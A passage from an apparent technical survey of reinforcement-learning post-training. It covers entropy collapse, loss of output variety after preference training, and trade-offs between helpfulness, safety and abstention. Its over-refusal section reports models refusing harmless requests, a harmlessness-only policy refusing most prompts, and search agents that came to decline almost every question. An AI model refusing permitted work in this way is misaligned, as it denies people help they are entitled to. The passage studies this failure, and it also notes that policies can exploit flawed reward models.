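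Training does not always follow this relation between entropy and accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition still rose, ending above that of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed. Across their training, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding test, 0.42 on AIME 2024 and close to zero on another maths test, whereas Cui's formula implies a negative correlation in every case.

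In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The run followed the typical sequence. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, which for a choice between two tokens is equivalent to the less likely token's probability falling from 4.6% to 1.3%. The responses within each group became alike, so their rewards did too, and learning stalled.

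Entropy can fall much faster. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), GRPO's entropy started at about 0.25 nats and dropped most of the way to zero within 50 steps. It fell almost as fast with one update per batch as with eight, so reusing old samples was not the main cause.

Low entropy also tends to lead to even lower entropy. *STARE* (2026) derives this feedback from an approximate model of GRPO, in which the downward pressure grows as entropy falls. The runs in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* fit this prediction. A model given one pass of supervised fine-tuning lost 37% of its entropy between steps 10 and 400, and its pass@10 rose from 75% at step 50 to a peak of 82%. A model given 5.8 passes started with less than a quarter as much entropy and lost 78% of it. Its pass@10 fell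 from 53% to 18% between steps 50 and 200.

### Harmless confidence or a trap

Falling entropy may simply mean that a policy has learned which answers are right. In the three-response example, entropy is zero whether the policy always gives the best response or always gives the 0.8 response. Without a penalty or bonus, the optimum has almost no entropy, so a policy can't reach it and stay varied.

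The main run in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* supports this objection. Entropy dropped from 0.72 to about 0.11 nats in 120 steps and then held steady. Both random seeds reached their highest accuracy after that, one at step 150 and the other at the last step, 199. Verma also reports runs in which low entropy accompanied useful learning.

The usual reply is to look at reward as well as entropy. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang et al., 2026) counts a fall in entropy as premature collapse only if it is sustained and the reward on final answers stays flat over the same period. This rule would not have flagged the harmless case while accuracy was still rising. But it would flag a policy that had reached the best possible reward, so the developer still needs evidence that higher rewards are attainable.

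*Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) argues that entropy collapse is more than benign sharpening, because it often accompanies other training failures. Jin and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the model's increased confidence is justified. Training made their model more certain of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the difference in certainty between them, most strongly in the runs with the lowest entropy.

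Average entropy can also mislead in both directions. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) simulated a policy whose wording became more uniform while its real choices stayed equally varied, and measured entropy fell by 46%. In another simulation, the variety of real choices fell by 79%, yet measured entropy rose by 9%. Reading a sample of responses to the same prompt is a useful check on measured entropy.

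### From checkable answers to preference rewards

Almost all the experimental evidence on entropy collapse comes from maths, code and search tasks with known answers. The experiment by Tai and colleagues is the closest to preference training, because a language model grades each answer between 0 and 1, but the grader compares the answer with a known correct one. None of these experiments trains a policy against a reward model fitted to human preferences.

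The softmax theory carries over best to preference rewards because it applies to any fixed set of scores. It even suggests that plateaus are more likely with these rewards, since they give many responses scores just below the best. Suk and Duan's limit applies only to rewards of 0 and 1. Reinforcing likely tokens lowers entropy under any reward, but Cui's fitted curve may not hold for every reward.

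Preference training also often keeps a KL penalty, so a flat reward may not mean the policy is stuck in a local optimum. With the reference probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% from the three-response example and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the 0.8 response 55% of the time and the best one 45%. Training that levels off at a mean reward of 0.89 would then have reached the optimum for that β, and more exploration could not improve on it. Halving β would raise the optimal probability of the best response to 86%.

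Helping a stuck policy explore may lead it to exploits of a flawed reward as well as to better answers, a risk that checkable tasks mostly lack. A developer who revives training this way should therefore check true quality again, even if it was stable before.

### Keeping alternatives alive

One remedy is to let rare tokens become more likely faster. DAPO raised the upper clipping margin from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower margin unchanged, so a token with a probability of 1% can reach 1.28% in one batch instead of 1.2%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this prevented collapse and increased entropy. Widening the lower margin to 0.28 made the collapse worse, because it let rare tokens become less likely faster. Removing clipping preserved more entropy than the default setting did, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that clipping reduces entropy.

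For Verma's search agent, the wider upper margin only postponed the collapse. A constant entropy bonus had already failed, because a small one didn't stop entropy from falling and a large one made the output incoherent. Jin and colleagues' method avoids this problem by increasing the bonus while entropy is below the target and decreasing it while entropy is above.

Cui and colleagues target the covariance that drives the fall in entropy. For each token, they multiply the deviations of its log-probability and its advantage from their averages. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a few tokens for which this product is high, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of such tokens. Verma applied Clip-Cov to about two tokens in 10,000, together with the wider upper margin. Entropy swung up and down, settled near 0.73 nats and was drifting towards 0.64 at step 750.

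Between steps 500 and 750 of that run, accuracy rose by 5.6 and 8.4 points on two tests of about 36 questions each. The margin of error on tests this small is 16 points, so these gains could be chance. On tests with 500 questions, the agent scored 7 to 11 points lower than on the small ones, but the Clip-Cov version still ranked first among the agent's versions. This supports the method on one task but doesn't separate its effect from that of the wider margin.

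Other methods reweight the updates or change how responses are sampled. *ReCo* (2026) reweights GRPO's updates, and a small Qwen model finished with an entropy of 0.164 nats instead of 0.041 at a similar KL divergence. In *Let It Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) start each response at a high sampling temperature and lower it as the response grows, on the grounds that early tokens determine the approach. On maths problems, this found correct answers within 16 attempts more often than a fixed temperature did, though the advantage shrank during training.

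Any remedy can seem to delay collapse just by slowing learning. *Headroom-Drift Replay* therefore compares runs at the same training score instead of the same step.

Rollback is used only after a policy gets stuck. Tai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that could use search and image tools up to 75 times per task. When entropy fell sharply and reward stopped rising, they restored the policy and the optimiser's state from the step 20 checkpoint. They then raised the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. Generating responses took about 25 minutes per step, so discarding a few steps lost far less time than starting again would have.

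Entropy recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and the agent scored higher in validation than in the original run. This suggests that the agent could learn beyond the original plateau. But Tai and colleagues changed the bonus and the learning rate in the same run, so either change could account for the recovery. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the resumed run's final validation, the agent scored 42.3% with up to 75 tool turns, but it scored only 35.7% on the same benchmark with 50.

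## Loss of variety in the outputs of preference-trained models

A reward model scores one response at a time, so a policy loses no reward by giving everyone the same good answer. If a thousand people ask for a metaphor about time and each reads that time is a river, all of them may be satisfied, even though they all received the same idea. Entropy collapse can cause this loss of variety, but so can a training run that goes well and reaches its optimum.

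### Variety within a prompt, across prompts and across models

Variety within a prompt is how much a model's responses differ when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. Variety across prompts is how much its answers to different prompts differ. For example, a model has lost variety across prompts if every story it writes has the same plot. Variety across models is how much different models' answers to the same prompt differ.

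Variety within a prompt, across prompts and between models can change separately. A model that always compares time to a river and love to a garden has no variety within a prompt but some across prompts. If another model always compares time to a thief, the two models differ, although neither varies its response to that prompt. If both models output "river" half the time and "thief" half the time, each varies, but a user gains nothing by using the second model as well.

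Researchers usually convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare pairs by cosine similarity. This is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. One minus the average similarity is a simple measure of variety. The Vendi score instead gives an effective number of different responses. It takes the table of similarities among K responses, divides it by K, finds the eigenvalues λ and computes

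exp( −Σ λ log λ )

The score is 1 if all K responses are identical and K if they have nothing in common. Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 count as 1.38 responses.

One can also label the idea in each response and apply the same formula to the ideas' shares of the responses. The largest share is worth reporting too, because shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give an effective number of 1.9, almost the same as the 2 given by two equally common ideas.

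### What researchers have measured

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n and RLHF. RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were less varied, both for a single input and across inputs. Later work confirmed the loss of variety but attributed much of it to an earlier stage of training.

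Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared output diversity across the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers release a checkpoint after every stage. The Think version first learned from reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's supervised checkpoint and continued with examples from more sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The RL-Zero versions skipped the supervised and DPO stages. To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated the average distance between the responses' embeddings.

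| Version | Change after supervised fine-tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

All figures are percentages of the base model's variety. Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came before any preference training, while DPO removed almost a quarter of the base model's variety from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the supervised examples, but the two versions also had different training histories. None of the versions was trained with PPO against a reward model, so only the DPO column shows the effect of preference training.

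On story prompts, the variety of meaning in Think's outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while the variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so measuring only wording would have missed the loss.

The best-known evidence on similarity across models comes from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Within a single model, the average similarity of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, similarity averaged 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to different requests. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

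Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request share a topic and a style whatever ideas they contain. In Jiang's data, pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang's tests, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so the models do repeat ideas, but less than the original comparison suggested.

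Jiang and colleagues had also described the metaphors about time as two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original responses and found that 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. Many other ideas appeared, but each was rare.

Neither study has a usable sample of human answers. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might choose it often too. Jiang and colleagues describe the 0.1 to 0.2 range as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline. They did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results don't show that RLHF made the models alike.

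### How the objective concentrates probability

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often has an optimum with little variety. Dividing the optimal probabilities of two responses A and B cancels Z and leaves

π_opt(A) / π_opt(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

Suppose the reference model produces responses A and B equally often, and A scores 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer A in 52.5% of comparisons.

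| β | How many times more common A becomes | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | practically 100% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a difference that people can hardly detect determines which response everyone receives.

If A and B have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another. Lowering β removes the wrong answers, but the optimum still gives the common correct answer 15 times as often as the rare one.

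Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, compare the optimal policy with the human preferences it is supposed to reflect. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and the reward model captures this exactly. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both equally often, the policy gives A 70% of the time. If the reference model instead gives A 90% of the time, the policy's share of A rises to 95%. With the original reference model and β = 0.1, it rises to 99.98%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority's choice almost disappears, preference collapse. Better labels can't prevent it, because it can occur even when the reward model has no errors, as in this example.

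The reference model's probabilities can also outweigh the majority's preference. If the reference model outputs A only 10% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 outputs A 21% of the time, although most people prefer A.

Matching a 70–30 split in raters' preferences makes sense when a model suggests a drink, but if 30% of raters prefer a false answer, the model shouldn't give that answer 30% of the time.

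These results describe the optimum, which real training may never reach. Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so its optimum puts all probability on the top-scoring responses. RL-Zero still kept 93% of the base model's variety, partly because many of the 15 tasks had little to do with the rewards it was trained on.

### Familiar text in the preference data

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) points to a cause in the preference data, which it calls typicality bias. Raters tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, even when a less familiar alternative is just as good. Familiar text is also text to which a pretrained model gives a high probability, so one can write the bias as

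reward = quality + α × log π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives probabilities proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( quality / β )

Training widens any difference in probability between two equally good responses. If the reference model gives one three times as often as the other, and α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 9 to 1. If β is 0.02 instead, the exponent is 6 and the ratio becomes 729 to 1. A developer can estimate α by checking how often raters choose the more likely of two equally correct responses.

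Reward models can also introduce arbitrary gaps between scores. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with the scores of six leading reward models. The ratings and scores agreed less on responses that people had rated about equally. Some drop in agreement is unavoidable because noise matters more when real differences are small. But when β is low, even meaningless score gaps lead to large differences in the probabilities the policy assigns to responses.

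### How training drops equally good answers

Training can also remove an answer that the optimal policy would keep. As the growth equation showed, the plain policy gradient increases the more common of two equally good behaviours faster. Random sampling also adds drift.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. The optimum keeps the two numbers in their starting ratio, so it explains a complete collapse to 1 only if the starting model almost never gave 2. It can't explain the runs that settled on 2, which must have drifted there.

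When outputs differ slightly in reward, longer training reduces variety further, because under the replicator equation even a small constant gap in reward eventually leads to collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this pressure comes from maximising expected reward, and that a KL penalty counteracts it without removing it.

### What the loss costs, and when it is welcome

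Repeated sampling helps only if the samples differ. If a policy's rewards are normally distributed, halving their standard deviation halves the expected gain from best-of-16 sampling.

Karouzos and colleagues measured the effect of lost variety on majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers. On school maths problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, but Think already answered 93% correctly and had little room to improve. Two versions that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems allow a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On a programming test, Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt per problem (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with sixteen (95.7% to 98.2%).

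In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct, yet a judge model preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. These comparisons can't detect the loss of variety because the judge sees only one story from each model.

On PRISM, which includes contested questions about values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. The measurement doesn't show whether any views disappeared, or which ones. If views do disappear, users lose information about how people disagree. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. A model that always gives the majority's answer would give the same advice whether 51% or 90% of customers wanted the meat dish.

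But much of the variety in a base model's outputs consists of mistakes, which training should remove. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct responses only. On the programming test HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss in variety remained, so training had mostly removed errors. On maths problems 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on a test of following precise instructions 83% did. Low variety also does harm when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, majority voting lowered every model's accuracy.

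### Remedies in the objective

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimum gives all good responses the same probability. Their method, MARA, picks an anchor z, the likeliest response under the reference model among those that score above a threshold. Every response y above the threshold then receives

r(z) + β × ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

MARA gives a good response a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference model. In the formula for the optimum, this bonus exactly cancels the difference in reference probabilities between good responses. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often.

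The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests. Forward KL, in the last row, swaps the roles of the policy and the reference model in the penalty.

| Method | Training reward | Score from another reward model | Distinct answers | Semantic variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
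| MARA | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA barely lowered the training reward and scored higher with the other reward model. The gain in variety is less certain, because the counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25 and only the forward version's lead over RLOO is larger than the noise, by a small margin. No method restored the semantic variety that the model had before training.

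Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching as a remedy. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for responses that the reference model gives reasonably often. The optimum then reproduces the Bradley–Terry shares among those responses, such as 70% and 30%. With Llama-2-7B and β = 1, preference matching reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. At β = 0.1, the version with the lowest divergence reduced it from 1.53 to 1.33, but responses became almost twice as long and perplexity, which should be low, rose from 5.48 to 6.17. Entropy was 0.90, compared with 0.92 under standard RLHF, so the outputs were no more varied overall.

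*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The probabilities stop changing when this quotient is the same for every outcome, meaning they are proportional to the rewards. Three responses with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 would end at 50%, 40% and 10%. This keeps the good alternative, but one user in ten still gets the bad response.

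A developer can also train for users who will choose among several samples. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with responses on a scale from 0 to 1. One user wants 0, the other wants 1, and each user's reward is 1 minus the squared distance from what they want. Training on the average reward produces 0.5 every time, which gives both users a reward of 0.75. If each user will pick the better of two samples, the best policy spreads its responses evenly over the scale, and each user gets 0.83 on average, though a user who takes a single sample from this policy averages 0.67.

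### Remedies in the data, the training and the prompt

Supervised examples from more sources helped Instruct regain a median of 40% of the variety that Think's supervised stage had removed. DPO then removed much of that gain, and both versions ended with about a third of the base model's variety. RL-Zero skipped both stages and preserved variety, but its versions solved only 50% to 61% of the school maths problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

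Wider upper clipping margins and adaptive entropy bonuses change the training dynamics so that rare tokens don't lose nearly all their probability. But a policy can keep its entropy up by varying only its wording, so a developer who uses these methods to preserve variety should measure the variety of ideas as well as entropy.

One way to seek more variety without retraining a model is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective one, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective number of directions of spread in a model's embeddings from 17.4 to 28.9. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could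 be due to chance, and the researchers did not measure quality. *Verbalized Sampling* instead asks the model to list several responses with their probabilities.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, because making Think answer without its usual reasoning lowered accuracy on all six checkable tasks and restored almost no variety. They did not test rewording the request, which can work as long as the alternatives still have some probability. In the case of the metaphors about time, the rare ideas still had some probability, since they appeared in answers to the plain request.

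## Measured trade-offs between helpfulness, safety and other criteria

Among the Olmo 3 versions, RL-Zero kept far more variety than Think but solved fewer school maths problems, so neither is better overall. Developers face the same kind of choice between helpfulness and safety, and between answering a question and admitting ignorance. Sometimes the two criteria conflict, but in other cases a better model could improve on both.

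### The Pareto front

One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model dominates. A model on the front can gain on one criterion only by losing on another, while a model below it can improve without such a loss.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured two errors in 21 open-weight models. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and harmful compliance means giving an unsafe answer to a harmful one. The table shows both errors for five of the models on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

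| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | On the front of these five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | Yes |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | No, Qwen and Falcon do better on both |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | No, Qwen, Falcon and Llama do better on both |

Llama refuses far more harmless requests than Qwen and still complies with slightly more harmful ones, so its extra refusals don't make it safer. A model can also be on the Pareto front and still be a poor choice. DeepSeek is on the front, but it refuses only half a percentage point fewer harmless requests than Qwen and complies with almost 30 points more harmful ones.

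Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). If all the models were on one Pareto front, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. The models must therefore differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and not only in how cautious they are. Most of the models are small and no longer current, and the two judge models' grades differed much more on harmful compliance than on over-refusal.

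A front drawn from existing models shows only what developers have achieved, and a new model may lie beyond it. One can calculate the true front in a simple case, such as the example from Takakura and colleagues in which one user wants a response of 0 and another wants 1. Always giving 0.5 earns each user a reward of 0.75. Moving the response to 0.4 raises the first user's reward to 0.84 and lowers the second's to 0.64. No policy can raise both rewards above 0.75, so this conflict is real. A policy that gives 0 half the time and 1 the other half earns each user 0.5 on average, which puts it below the front because always giving 0.5 would be better for both.

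### Helpfulness against harmlessness

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected nearly 170,000 comparisons, with separate sets for helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that a reward model trained mainly on one criterion did worse than chance at predicting preferences on the other. The criteria conflict when a request is harmful, because assisting is more helpful but refusing is more harmless.

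Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, measured how the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affects a policy. They started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and used PPO to train one policy on a helpfulness reward alone and another on a harmlessness reward alone. They trained a third on both rewards with their own method, GAPO.

At each step, GAPO computes a separate gradient for each criterion, rescales the gradients and looks for the weighted average with the smallest length. If both gradients have length 1, the two weights are always one half. Each criterion then improves in proportion to

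(1 + cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between the gradients. This is 1 when they point the same way, 0.25 at 120 degrees and 0 only when they are exactly opposite. As long as the gradients don't cancel, a small enough step improves both criteria.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) calls a policy Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the criteria's gradients is zero. Every policy on the Pareto front meets this condition if it is free to move in any direction, but a policy below the front can meet it too, just as a local optimum can be worse than the best policy. GAPO is therefore guaranteed only to stop at a Pareto stationary policy, which may still be improvable on both criteria.

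The table gives the scores on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Li and colleagues used for training.

| Policy | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Share of harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Trained only for helpfulness | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Trained only for harmlessness | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

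The policy trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, which gave it a nearly perfect safety record but a far lower helpfulness score than before training. GAPO beat the starting policy on both criteria, so the starting policy was below the Pareto front. The criteria conflict among the three trained policies, none of which dominates another. GAPO scored 2 points lower on helpfulness than the policy trained only for helpfulness, and almost 20 points higher on harmlessness.

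On prompts from Anthropic's dataset, which none of the policies had trained on, the helpfulness specialist scored lower than GAPO even on helpfulness (9.44 against 12.56), and much lower on harmlessness (−5.02 against 9.82). A policy that appears to be at one end of the front on familiar prompts can therefore be well below it on others. The specialist may have over-optimised its single reward, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

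Li and colleagues calculated these scores with the same reward models they had used for training, which favours any policy that learned to exploit those models. As a check, they had GPT-4o compare each policy with the starting policy on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful answers. On each criterion, GAPO did about as well as the policy specialised for it. But with so few prompts, this check could miss differences of several percentage points.

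### Over-refusal in 2026

Reflection tested Beam on 1,500 conversations written by people, about half of which tried to get around its safety training. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and answered 81.5% of the harmless ones. Redirecting means helping with a different goal, such as by offering safety resources. No other open-weight model in the comparison refused or redirected more of the harmful requests, and none matched Beam's rate while answering more of the harmless ones. Most of Beam's mistakes were on borderline requests.

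| Request | Correct behaviour | How often Beam did it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Borderline but harmless | Answer | 70.8% |
| Borderline but harmful | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

A simple model of refusal explains why a policy that refuses more harmful requests tends to answer fewer harmless ones. Suppose the policy scores how harmful each request looks and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 2 apart. With the threshold halfway between the means, the policy answers 84% of harmless requests and refuses 84% of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 raises correct refusals to 93% but cuts correct answers to 69%. If the policy instead becomes better at telling the requests apart, so that the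 means are 3 apart, a threshold halfway between them gets 93% of both kinds right.

Beam's final rates match a separation of about 2.1. Reflection also reports the relative change in each rate during reinforcement learning, and then during the merge of the resulting model with one trained for coding and other agent tasks. These changes and the final rates together give approximate figures for the earlier stages.

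| Stage | Refuses or redirects harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 86% | 83% | 2.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% | 2.1 |
| After merging | 88.9% | 81.5% | 2.1 |

On this reading, reinforcement learning mostly made the policy more cautious, and merging reversed much of that. The training tasks may explain the caution. Reflection used five harmful requests for every harmless one, so a general habit of refusing earned a reward on most tasks. Reflection reported the same pattern in earlier versions of Beam but did not test this explanation.

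A larger model made the trade-off much smaller. When Reflection increased the model it used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, over-refusal on an early version of the test fell by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%.

Over-refusal matters most on prompts that touch on sensitive subjects. On 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Beam refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%. Twelve other open-weight models refused between 1.7% and 4.3%. Some of these refusals were probably correct, because the collection may still contain harmful requests.

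Older tests of over-refusal no longer separate the leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models consistently refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older test, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject.

Some of the refusals that such tests record come from separate classifiers rather than from preference training. On the hard version of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts before Anthropic's Opus 5 could finish answering, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the policy would not change that part.

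### Answering against abstaining

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or decline. If a wrong answer earns no less than declining, guessing is always worthwhile, however small the chance of being right. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, declining earns a and a wrong answer earns w. A model with a probability p of being right should answer only if

p > (a − w) / (1 − w)

Beam's rewards of 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer put this threshold at 50%. A reward of 0.8 for declining would raise the threshold to 80%. Keeping the reward for declining at 0.5 but giving wrong answers −1 would raise the threshold to 75%.

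If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the reward gap between declining and answering is 0.5 − p. The gap is 0.45 when p is 0.05 and 0.05 when p is 0.45. By the growth equation, abstention should spread first on questions the model almost always gets wrong, and much more slowly on those where p is just below the 0.5 threshold.

Beam's rate of confident errors on held-out test questions fell during training, though its knowledge did not grow. Its accuracy on questions it already knew stayed about the same, which suggests that it had learned when to decline and not simply to decline more. However, this accuracy was measured on only 117 questions, too few to rule out a modest loss.

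By design, Beam loses some correct answers when it declines questions. If it declines 100 questions on which it would have been right 40% of the time, it avoids 60 wrong answers and loses 40 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do, which differs between a quiz and a medical question. Reflection reports accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because one combined score can hide whether a model gives too many wrong answers or abstains too often.

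The threshold also describes only optimal behavior, which training can fail to reach. The search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain* ended up refusing almost every question, even though their rewards made answering worthwhile above 5% confidence.

Models can be trained to abstain more often without measurable harm to their other abilities. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes training vision-language models to decline questions when the image doesn't contain the answer. Supervised fine-tuning and a preference method called ORPO raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95%, while DPO produced rates from 31% to 89%, depending on the model. None of the trained models refused any of 176 ordinary requests to describe an image, and their scores on MMMU, a general test of image understanding, did not change detectably. But some responses combined a refusal with an answer, so the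 refusal rates overstate how often the models withheld an answer.

### The alignment tax

Preference training can also weaken abilities that it doesn't target. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, a term that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to Askell and colleagues (2021). *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the tax as the reference model's average score on a set of general tests minus the trained policy's average.

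OpenAI saw such losses on standard language tests when it trained InstructGPT in 2022, and reduced them by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues later found that RLHF lowered scores in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they compared, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a small loss remained.

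Much larger losses have appeared in reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained three of them for safety on 1,000 examples, using two datasets. One paired harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, with reasoning accuracy averaged over three tests.

| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
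|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much less safe. Safety training on short refusals then removed nearly all harmful answers, but reasoning accuracy fell below where it had been before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that this trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

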